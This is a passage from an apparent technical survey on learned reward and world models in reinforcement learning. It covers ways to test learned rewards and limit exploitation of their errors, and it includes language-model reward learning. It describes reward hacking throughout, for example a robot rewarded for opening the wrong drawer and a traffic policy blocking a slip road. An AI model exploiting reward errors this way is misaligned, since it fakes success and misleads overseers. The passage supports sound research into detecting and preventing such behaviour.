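Exploitation can also appear late and suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true and learned returns rose together at first, then the true return collapsed while the learned return kept rising.

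### Learned judges of robot behaviour

Robotics teams increasingly take their rewards from models that score a robot's behaviour using camera images and a written instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) describes two mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a run that ended with a monkey held above a towel instead of resting on it, and only 2 out of 5 to a run in which the robot successfully opened a drawer. Errors like these reinforce the wrong behaviour and weaken the signal for the right behaviour.

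An agent can earn all its reward from a reward model's false positives. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general vision-language model judged whether an agent had finished a nut-assembly task, and often gave the reward too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

That failure is easy to spot by watching the robot, but *CriticHack* (2026) describes one that is easier to miss because real success rises at the same time. A robot policy had to open a particular drawer, and a learned reward model called Robometer scored its attempts. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate of opening a different drawer by 10.9. When the simulator's completion signal supplied the reward, the same training raised only the success rate. The same effect as with Robometer appeared with a second reward model and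 in training for a physical robot.

A policy can learn to open the wrong drawer even if the reward model scores successes above wrong-drawer runs. Suppose a run that gets nowhere scores 0.1, opening the wrong drawer scores 0.6 and opening the right one scores 0.9. If 60%, 10% and 30% of early runs end these ways, the average score is 0.39. Training that reinforces above-average runs then makes both kinds of drawer-opening more common. According to *CriticHack*, whether a failure is reinforced depends on how it scores against the runs it can replace, most of which are lower-scoring failures.

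Learned judges can also damage a dynamics model when a team uses them to train it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained video models of robot tasks on the scores of two general-purpose video judges. They found four kinds of undeserved credit:

- Blur, shadow or an object in the foreground hid a physical defect.
- Almost nothing moved, which left little to get wrong.
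- The background lost its detail.
- The video matched the instruction but broke the laws of physics.

A video with a hidden defect scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality, and a physically impossible one scored 3 out of 5 for physics. Because these examples were selected and the scores mostly fluctuated within a narrow range during training, they are better evidence that the judges miss some faults than that training steadily pushed the model towards those faults. For a robot policy later trained in such a video model, the same faults would be errors in the dynamics.

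### World models that predict success too often

The most useful error for a policy to exploit in a robot's world model is a predicted success where the robot would fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They took successful recordings of simulated tasks and altered the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early. They ran the altered actions in the simulator to find out which failed, then gave them to a published world model that outputs a value for the expected outcome. In the table, a value above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success.

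| Task set | Failures predicted as successes | Successes predicted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79% | 31% |
| Spatial | 66% | 37% |
| Object | 55% | 57% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% | Nearly 100% |

In the last row, the model predicted failure for almost everything, so the low figure for failures doesn't mean the model was better. In all four sets, the values separated successes from failures about as well as random guessing would. Yet the same model succeeded in at least 98% of attempts when it controlled the robot.

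Xu and colleagues trace this to the training data. If each recorded situation comes with only one action, a model can predict the outcome correctly without learning what any other action would have done. They saw the same pattern in a video model of a real robot arm. After further training on successful demonstrations alone, the model predicted outcomes that looked like successes for 27 of 30 action sequences that had failed. These tests measured only predictions, and no policy had yet trained against them.

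Jiang and colleagues measured what happens when policies exploit the learned reward. In their example, a grasp succeeds in the imagined video but fails on the real robot. A learned reward model that scores the video can count the grasp as a success. They compared a policy before any imagined practice with two later versions. One practised with WMPO, an earlier method that uses the world model like an ordinary simulator, and the other with WoVR, which limits the policy's exposure to the model's errors. The table gives success rates in percent.

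| Tasks | Before practice | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, average of four sets | 40.5 | 50.9 | 69.5 |
| Simulated, long tasks only | 13.8 | 13.8 | 35.8 |
| Real Franka arm | 51.1 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| Real Piper arm | 15.5 | 18.9 | 28.9 |

Practice with WMPO never made the policy worse in these tests. The model's errors seem to have reduced the possible gain, and to have eliminated it on the long tasks, where they have the most steps to build up. WoVR also has a larger and more accurate video model, so its lead doesn't come only from limiting exploitation. On the Piper arm, WMPO's gain was three successes in 90 trials (17 instead of 14), which could easily be luck.

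## Testing a learned reward and limiting the damage

Predicted return rises both when a policy improves and when it exploits an error in the learned reward, so a team needs other ways to test that reward. The easiest tests use only recorded data, while tests that train new policies take more work but can find faults that never show up in recorded data.

### Held-out labels and demonstrations

A team can set aside some labelled runs before fitting r̂, then compare the predicted scores with the labels. The order of the scores usually matters more than their size. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures how closely a learned reward and the true one agree when ranking recorded runs. Its evaluation stops at ranking because its tasks are long and have continuous states, so training any policy takes a lot of computation and finding the best one is intractable.

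Accuracy over all runs can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs succeeded. One reward model accepts 40 of the successes and no failures, while another accepts all 50 successes and 30 failures. Their accuracies are close, at 99% and 97%, but a policy trained on the second model can earn full reward by repeating one of the 30 failures. For this reason, *FOUNDER* (2025), which derives rewards from text prompts and a world model, prioritizes precision (the share of accepted runs that succeeded) over recall (the share of successes accepted).

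The corresponding test for an inferred reward is how well it predicts the choices in held-out demonstrations. A wrong reward can also pass this test. In the two-room example, the reward ln π predicts the demonstrator's choices perfectly but sends the agent to the wrong room once the actions swap.

Held-out data also cover only recorded behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that training on a reward changes which situations the policy encounters, so accuracy on the earlier situations guarantees little. For example, the reward model that overrated room C would have scored perfectly on held-out labels from rooms A and B.

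### Distances between reward functions

If a trusted reward r exists, a team can compare the learned reward r̂ with it. Subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by 10 changes its values but leaves the best policy the same. Subtraction also misses the disagreement between a tiny reward and its negative, which have almost equal values but rank all policies in opposite orders.

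Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both shaping and scale. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, U, Y) − r(s, U, Y) − γr(X, U, Y)]

The average E is over random states X and Y and a random action U. Shaping with a function Φ changes the first term by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and changes the average by exactly the opposite amount, so it cancels. The distance then depends only on the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions:

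D = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

A distance of 0 means that the rewards are equivalent on those transitions, and 1 means that they are opposites.

In the two rooms, the standard form of the true reward is 0.45 for every step into B and −0.45 for every step into A. The standard form of ln π is 0.45 for "move" in A and "stay" in B, and −0.45 for the other two actions, regardless of where the actions lead. The two forms agree on the four transitions that can happen in the original building, so the distance there is 0. They have opposite signs on the four that can happen in the swapped building, which gives a distance of 1. Over all eight transitions, the distance is 0.71. EPIC can therefore expose a reward that will fail under new dynamics, but only if the comparison includes transitions that have not happened yet.

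Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show what a poor choice of transitions can miss. It is correct everywhere in a maze except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.017 on transitions from a random policy, which rarely gets past a wall in the maze, and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, who has no reason to visit the spot. The distance is 0.40 on a mixture of the two policies, which often gets round the wall and then strays.

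EPIC also comes with a guarantee. The loss from using the best policy for r̂ is at most

16K‖r‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖r‖ is the typical size of the reward and K measures how badly the chosen transitions under-represent those that the best policies make. The bound is loose. With all eight transitions of the two rooms weighted equally, K is 8, and the bound says nothing useful unless D is below about 0.01.

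*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD, one of two later distances that take the dynamics into account. DARD uses them to avoid scoring r̂ on transitions far from r̂'s training data, where r̂'s output is arbitrary. It is reliable only if the dynamics stay much the same after deployment. With the original building's dynamics, the DARD distance between ln π and the true reward is 0, which gives no warning about the swap.

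STARC, from Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances that also treats two rewards as equal if they differ only in how they divide an action's average reward among its possible next states. The worst-case loss is small if and only if the STARC distance is small. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.78 for EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for STARC. Estimates from samples are less dependable. In a simulated robot-arm task, noise raised the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself from its true value of 0 to 0.90. The estimated distance to the reward's negative was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the candidates correctly. EPIC also needs sampling in large environments, because the exact calculation requires access to every transition (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

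All three distances need a reference reward, which the problem lacks. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for datasets that contain true rewards. For other cases, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to a large set of human judgements and comparing cheaper models with it. A team can also compare several learned rewards with one another, on the grounds that a result is more likely to be right if different methods reach it. But models fitted to the same biased labels will also agree.

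### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

Many methods train a policy and a reward model together, then report how well that policy performs. Its performance may be due to earlier versions of the reward, so a stricter test is to freeze r̂, train a new policy on it from scratch, and have people judge the result.

Gleave and colleagues ran this test in the maze, first with the wall in its original position and then with the wall moved. The distances in the table use the mixture of policies, and the other numbers are true returns, where higher is better.

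| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside it | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

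The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards performed as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the same frozen rewards failed, even in the original maze.

When the wall was moved, training on the true reward produced a slightly worse policy than training on the reward fitted to comparisons, so some of the variation comes from the training algorithm. A team can tell whether training or the learned reward r̂ caused a bad result by checking the newly trained policy's predicted return under r̂. A low return means training failed to optimise r̂, while a high return for behaviour that people dislike means r̂ is wrong.

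Training a policy for longer while learning its reward can make that reward less reusable. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) fitted rewards to simulated judges' comparisons of a simulated running robot's behavior. They varied how long the policy trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the original policy but worsened new policies trained from scratch on the learned reward. The researchers suspect that a skilled policy supplies mostly good runs to compare, which leaves little evidence about how an untrained policy should improve.

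They found a second cause in a small environment with an inside and an outside room, where the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policy rarely went outside, and individual networks sometimes gave high rewards to places there. Some fresh policies went to those places and earned almost nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks' outputs, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original, because the networks' random errors partly cancelled.

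Fresh policies should also train for longer than the original did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* found that longer training on its corrected rewards did no harm in traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually made an insulin-dosing policy worse.

### Retraining under changed dynamics

A reward can pass every test in one environment and still contain an error that shows up only in a new one. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a reward that correctly identifies the best of three states but ranks the other two in the wrong order. The agent behaves perfectly until the best state becomes unreachable, and then it goes to the worst state.

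*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a subtler case, in which the true reward was 1 when the agent reached and covered a goal block. A network fitted to expert runs learned a different reward that matched the true one during training. If the environment also contained an object that destroyed goal blocks, an agent following the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of 0.

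To look for such errors, a team can move obstacles, make actions less reliable or add objects, then train a fresh policy under each change. Each variant requires another round of training and judging. The test can't reveal errors that appear only under changes the team didn't think to make.

### Searching for high-scoring bad behaviour

In the last test, the team deliberately tries to break the reward. It trains several policies on r̂ with no safeguards, from unusual starting states and for longer than the real training run will last. It can also search the dynamics model for runs with a high predicted reward, as Reddy and colleagues did when choosing what to show their users. People then judge the runs that score best. They should also judge common behaviour that scores only moderately well, because a moderate score was enough to teach a robot to open the wrong drawer.

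Finding no bad runs is weak evidence that the learned reward is sound. If people see 50 independent high-scoring runs and object to none, up to about 6% of such runs could still be bad, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the kinds of run this search produces. Gleave and colleagues note that any test that treats the reward as a black box can predict the reward's behavior only on the transitions it visits.

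### Scoring one policy three ways

Once a policy disappoints, the team needs to know which of the two learned models to repair. Three scores for the same policy will usually show it:

1. the return that r̂ predicts on imagined rollouts
2. the return that r̂ gives to real runs
3. the return that people give to those same real runs

The first gap comes from replacing the learned dynamics with the real ones, and the second from replacing the learned reward with human judgement. If the scores are 15, 9 and 8, the dynamics model accounts for 6 of the 7 points lost and the reward model for 1. The table compares this case with the two failures from the building, both starting from A.

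| Case | Imagined, scored by r̂ | Real, scored by r̂ | Real, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong dynamics | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Locked door to room D | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrated room C | 13.5 | 13.5 | −9 |

More labels won't help with the locked door, and a better simulator won't help with room C.

People have to score the runs on the same scale as r̂, for instance by putting each step into a class with a fixed reward. The team also needs enough runs. If returns have a standard deviation of 3, the average of nine real runs has a standard error of 1, which is small compared with a first gap of 6 but as large as a first gap of 1. The second gap is easier to measure because both scores describe the same runs, so much of the random variation cancels.

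Errors in the reward model can also contribute to the first gap. Imagined frames may be blurred or distorted in ways that make r̂ score them too highly, even if it scores real frames correctly. Having people score the imagined runs as well shows which model is wrong. If they also give about 15, the dynamics model is predicting better outcomes than really happen. If they give 9, r̂ is scoring imagined frames too highly, and labels on such frames would help. Visual realism is a poor substitute for these scores. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in how researchers evaluate video models, away from visual quality and towards physical validity and usefulness for decisions.

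### Staying close to recorded behaviour

The simplest safeguard keeps the policy near behaviour for which there are data. For Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the policy that imitated the contractors and added a penalty for departing from it:

0.3 × Σ π(a | s) ln [π(a | s) / π_copy(a | s)]

The sum is 0.34 if the new policy always takes an action that the copy takes 71.1% of the time, and 6.9 if the copy takes that action once in a thousand times. The new policy can therefore depart far from the copy, but only where the training signal outweighs the larger penalty. The training rule also uses only whether an action did better or worse than expected, not by how much, so an absurdly high predicted reward has no more influence than a modest improvement. Dreamer 4's gains over imitation came from the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

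A penalty on actions doesn't directly limit where the actions lead. A car that always steers slightly too far left hardly differs from the recorded driver in any one state, but it ends up off the road. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, ORPO, instead penalises differences in how often the policy and a reference policy visit each state and action. This works best if the reference policy is already good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested penalties of this kind with reference policies that weren't, and they did worse than collecting new judgements.

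### Optimising against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, base the amount of caution on how far the designer trusts r̂. They assume that r̂ and the true reward have a known correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour, and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all rewards with that correlation. This resembles the worst-case choice within the feasible set, except that the set comes from an assumed correlation instead of demonstrations.

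The policy's average true reward per discounted step exceeds the reference policy's by at least

σ × [ρx − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − x²)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy, and x is how many standard deviations the policy's average r̂ lies above the reference policy's. χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions.

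Suppose the reference policy is the demonstrator who chooses B 71.1% of the time and earns 6.4 starting from A, and the new policy always goes to B. Then σ is 0.48, x is 0.54 and χ² is 0.82. With ρ = 0.9, the formula guarantees the new policy a return of at least 7.2. With ρ = 0.5, it guarantees only 4.7, so copying the demonstrator is safer. The guaranteed return equals the demonstrator's 6.4 when ρ is about 0.8. If r̂ is exactly right, the new policy earns 9 whatever value of ρ the designer assumed.

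Correlation doesn't help with room C unless it is perfect. The demonstrator never went there, so the true reward in C could be arbitrarily bad, and the method always avoids the room.

In five environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's. Liu and colleagues also derived a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which shows the weights that would hurt a given policy most. A team can use those weights to decide where to look for bad behaviour. The main difficulty is choosing ρ, which can't be measured without the true reward.

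### Penalising uncertain regions

The next remedy is an uncertainty penalty like the one that Zeng and colleagues used when inferring a reward from recordings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is usually the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the networks' predictions for room C average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1, and they all predict 1 for room B. With λ = 1, the penalised reward is 0.5 in C and 1 in B, so the agent stays in B.

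The idea became standard in 2020 with two methods for learning from fixed recordings. MOPO subtracts the penalty, and MOReL ends an imagined rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold. Later methods mostly change how they measure uncertainty. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) lists SUMO, which uses the distance to the nearest recorded data, and MOBILE, which uses disagreement about long-run values. It contrasts them with COMBO and RAMBO, which lower the values of imagined experience directly, without estimating uncertainty. Training several copies of a large diffusion model takes too much computation, so a method described in *Reinforcement Learning* uses a measure that needs less and is similar to MOReL's.

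The average score on 12 standard datasets of simulated locomotion has risen from 70.3 for MOPO to 80.0 for MOBILE, 81.5 for SUMO and 83.6 for VIPO, which dates from 2025. A score of 100 is roughly expert level. These datasets record the true reward, so the progress is mostly in handling errors in the dynamics model.

Disagreement among the networks measures a shortage of data but does not detect errors in the data. If every annotator scores room A too highly, all the networks learn the same mistake, so their outputs agree and trigger no penalty.

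### Shorter rollouts and their hidden cost

Errors in the dynamics build up over a rollout, so many methods imagine only a few steps from a recorded state and use a learned value function for everything after that. For a rollout of H steps, the estimated return is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H₋₁ + γᴴQ

where Q is the learned value at the last imagined state. The weight on Q is 0.95 after 5 steps with γ = 0.99, and 0.05 after 300. A short rollout therefore relies less on the dynamics model but much more on Q, and training can exploit errors in Q too.

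Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) found in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that rollout length matters once a method drops its penalties for uncertainty. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 dynamics networks and stops a rollout only when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Most rollouts could then run for dozens or hundreds of steps, and the average score on the 12 datasets was 80.1. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the recorded data cut the average to 22.5 and led to severe overestimates of value. In a method that penalises uncertainty, the penalty limits overestimates of Q, so short rollouts are less of a problem.

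### What caution costs

Every safeguard so far discourages behaviour that the data don't cover. Some of that behaviour is bad, but it may also include any large improvement on the demonstrator. Ni and colleagues illustrate the problem with two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first, which pays out half the time. The networks disagree about the second ten times as much as about the first, so an agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement always plays the first, even if the second pays out every time. NEUBAY's agent has a memory, so it can try the second machine briefly and then settle on the better one. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if the second is better.

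Adding a penalty to NEUBAY on the 12 datasets gave these average scores:

| Penalty weight λ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |

A small penalty makes no difference on average, but its effect varies widely between datasets. On one dataset from a moderately skilled hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 with poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with fairly good and varied behaviour, and only 3 of 15 with fairly good but narrow behaviour. Recordings from one competent demonstrator are closest to this last group, so someone who has only those should lean towards caution.

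Choosing λ also raises a practical problem. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment, a common practice in this field. A team without a true reward can do that only by asking people to judge the results.

The slot-machine strategy also assumes that the agent observes the true reward. An agent whose only reward is r̂ can learn during use that a door is locked, but not that r̂ overrates the room behind it. Even a single trial may be unacceptable when the action is, for example, giving a dose of insulin.

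### New judgements where the policy goes

New evidence reduces the need for caution, and a team needs little of it if they collect it in the right places. In the building with 100 unvisited rooms, the learned reward will rate only about two of them above B. The policy will choose those rooms, so the team doesn't have to search for them. If people correct the reward for each room the policy chooses, it should settle in B after about two corrections, without anyone labeling the other 98 rooms.

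*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* turns this into a procedure called PBRR. Its starting point is a reward that a person wrote by hand, but a learned r̂ could take its place:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from a reference policy.
3. Ask people which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit a correction to the reward, then return to step 1.

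Step 4 leaves the reward alone where it already ranks a pair correctly. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, the fit is biased toward lowering the worse run's score rather than raising the better run's, because raising scores would reward any mediocre behavior by the reference policy. Both biases weaken over the rounds so that later evidence can override them.

The tests covered lockdown rules, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small gardening game. In the traffic task, the original reward was the average speed, and the policy learned to block a slip road so that no slower cars could join. PBRR was well ahead of every other method tested in three of the four tasks after two rounds, and matched or beat them all in every task by the end. It also did well with a random reference policy. The preference comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward. Each round requires training a policy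 again.

If the dynamics model is wrong, the equivalent step is to record real transitions in the states the policy visits. Pushing the real door to room D once is enough to show that it is locked.

### Repairing the dynamics with human judgement

Some transitions are too dangerous or expensive to record. *RENEW* corrects the dynamics model by showing people imagined transitions and asking which one is more realistic. Its training formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the log-probability of each clip in place of its total reward. For two single transitions to which the dynamics model assigns probabilities p₁ and p₂, the predicted chance that a person picks the first is

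p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to walking through a wall and 0.3 to stopping in front of it. It then predicts a two-in-three chance that a person will find the first more realistic. When the person picks the second, training shifts probability from the first to the second.

The question has to be which run is more realistic. People asked which run does the task better may choose one that takes an impossible shortcut, such as the one through the locked door, and so reinforce the error.

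Most of the questions in *RENEW* are about situations in which several dynamics networks make different predictions. The table gives the percentage of transitions the model predicted correctly in mazes of four sizes, before any questions and after 1,600 answers.

| Maze | Before | Untargeted questions | *RENEW* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10×10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15×15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
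| 20×20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Targeting helps at every maze size, though by less than two points in the largest. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 untargeted answers made the model's predictions worse, while the same number of targeted answers improved them.

A program that knew the true dynamics, rather than people, supplied every answer, as in the tests of learning the dynamics from scratch. The tests measured how accurate the predictions were, not whether policies trained on them succeeded. A 10×10 maze has up to 400 combinations of square and move, so 97.2% accuracy can still leave about 11 wrong predictions for a policy to exploit.

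## Language models, where the dynamics are known and the reward is missing

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. This transition is deterministic and known in advance, so there is no need to learn a dynamics model.

The dynamics are no longer fully known when the model can search the web, run a program or talk with a user, because the next state then includes text the model did not write, such as a search result or a reply. Predicting that text requires a dynamics model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods avoid this prediction by handling one prompt at a time and treating the whole answer as a single action.

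Known dynamics also make the ambiguity of rewards easier to describe. Without discounting, the shaping terms cancel along an answer and leave only a term for the prompt. For a soft-optimal model,

R(answer) = ln π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

The model's behaviour determines the total reward of each complete answer, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that total divides among the tokens. For example, a reward of 3 on the last of three tokens leads to the same policy as a reward of 1 on each.

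### Rewards from comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asked two language models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that this could have changed and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

To build a reward model from such choices, a team usually takes a pretrained language model and replaces its output layer with one that produces a single number, r̂(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. Training fits these numbers to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which DROPJ used for clips of driving:

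P(person prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)))

If two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers the first. If the first scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%.

The formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to the same prompt changes none of the predictions, and no number of comparisons can reveal such a constant. An answer about politics that scores 4 therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer about cooking that scores 1. This does no harm when training a model on single answers, because the model can't choose its prompt, but it matters to a team that withholds every answer scoring below a fixed threshold.

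In the South African example, the preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and one comparison can't show which of these qualities led the person to choose it. If correct answers also tend to be longer in the rest of the data, the reward model may learn to reward length.

The formula also assumes that everyone shares one reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call this unreasonable for data pooled from many raters. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer the short answer and 40 always prefer the long one. The fitted reward gap between the two answers is about 0.4, the same as if every rater chose the short answer 60% of the time.

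### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

When a team has expert answers instead of comparisons, it normally uses supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each expert token given the text before it. This is behaviour cloning applied to text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a result that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the task's length, and describes learning a reward and a policy together as an alternative.

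Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that ordinary fine-tuning is already a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. Their proof starts from IQ-Learn, which calculates a reward from Q values. With certain transitions and no discounting, the implied reward of a token is Q(s, a) − V(s′). IQ-Learn adds these up along the expert's answer and subtracts the value of the starting state. The value at the end of the answer is zero, so the terms rearrange to

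Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s′)] − V(prompt) = Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] = Σ ln π(a | s)

The right-hand side is the log-probability of the expert's answer, which is what fine-tuning maximises. (The proof leaves out IQ-Learn's penalty on large rewards.)

A fine-tuned model therefore supplies a reward for every token, ln π(a | s). In the two-room example, this reward sent the agent to the wrong room after the actions swapped effects. That failure can't happen with a language model, because adding a token always has the same effect.

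The raw log-probabilities have a different fault, which is that they favour short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of ½ each have a total reward of −6.9, while a hundred such tokens have −69. Li and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s, a) = ln π_final(a | s) − ln π_half(a | s)

A token gets a high reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. One test changed the multiplier in a correct overtime pay calculation from 1.2 to 2.2 times the normal rate. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens.

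They then trained four fine-tuned models further on this reward, using the same prompts. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new models' answers to those of the fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons. Without the subtraction, the figure was only 40% to 51%, so the extra training made most of the models worse.

### Learning a reward from expert answers

Expert answers often come without the reasoning behind them. A model that reasons before answering could reach the expert's answer in countless ways, and fitting it exactly would mean summing over all of them. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid this sum with an adversarial method called RARO:

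1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. The same model, now acting as a critic, compares this answer with the expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.
3. Training rewards the critic for picking correctly and rewards the writer when the critic picks the writer's answer. A tie earns each of them a set partial reward.

Unlike GAIL's discriminator, which judges one example at a time, RARO's critic compares each answer with an expert's and can declare a tie when the two are equally good. On mathematics problems, removing the tie option lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, and having the critic judge answers one at a time lowered it to 36.9%.

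The table gives accuracy in percent for the first two tasks and, for poetry, the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. In Countdown, the model has to combine four whole numbers to make 24. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Best other method without an answer checker | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an answer checker |
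|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

The comparison with fine-tuning overstates what the learned reward contributes, because the fine-tuned model learned to answer without reasoning first. In mathematics, RARO led fine-tuning by 15 points but led the next-best method, which did use reasoning, by 8. RARO also needs enough tokens to reason. With 256 tokens per question, it solved 33.1% of Countdown problems, fewer than fine-tuning did, but with 4,096 it solved 61.3%.

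The critic remains useful after training. Using it to select among 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the smallest model's accuracy in mathematics from 41.3% to 53.6%.

### Learning a reward from expert reasoning

If the experts' reasoning is available, a critic can score the steps as well as the answer. A critic that simply separates the expert's reasoning from the model's may learn to recognise the expert's style. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the critic two mixed sets:

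- **Good examples:** the expert's reasoning, and any reasoning by the model that reaches the expert's answer.
- **Bad examples:** reasoning by the model that reaches a different answer, and expert reasoning with errors inserted.

This makes style a poor guide, but it also changes what the experiment tests, because matching the expert's answer on an arithmetic problem is almost the same as being correct. The critic therefore learns from something close to an answer checker.

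Fanconi and colleagues trained three models on each of three sets of questions. They tried using the learned reward to score only the end of the reasoning, every fifteenth token, or every token. With the best of these scoring options for each pairing of model and question set, the learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. Choosing the best option after seeing the results favours the learned reward, but scoring only the end would have beaten fine-tuning in the same seven cases.

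The results varied by dataset and model. On school arithmetic, scoring only the end gained 14 to 16 points over fine-tuning. On the two sets of broad scientific and medical questions, it gained less than 2 points with two of the models and lost 2 to 4 points with the third. Scoring every token was much less stable. With this reward, one model's accuracy in arithmetic was 38.4%, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising without any lasting gain in accuracy.

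### Whether an explicit reward adds anything

A reward model fitted to a dataset of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the dataset does. Swamy and colleagues therefore ask why one would fit a reward model and then train a policy on it, when direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods fit the policy to the comparisons in one step.

Under ideal conditions, fitting a policy directly to comparisons provably gives the same policy as fitting a reward model first and then optimising a policy against it. Suppose the available reward models are exactly the sums of log-probabilities, Σ ln π, for the available policies. Fitting the best reward model to the comparisons is then the same problem as fitting the best policy, π. The second stage finds the soft-optimal policy under Σ ln π, which is π itself. The proof assumes perfect optimisation at both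 stages.

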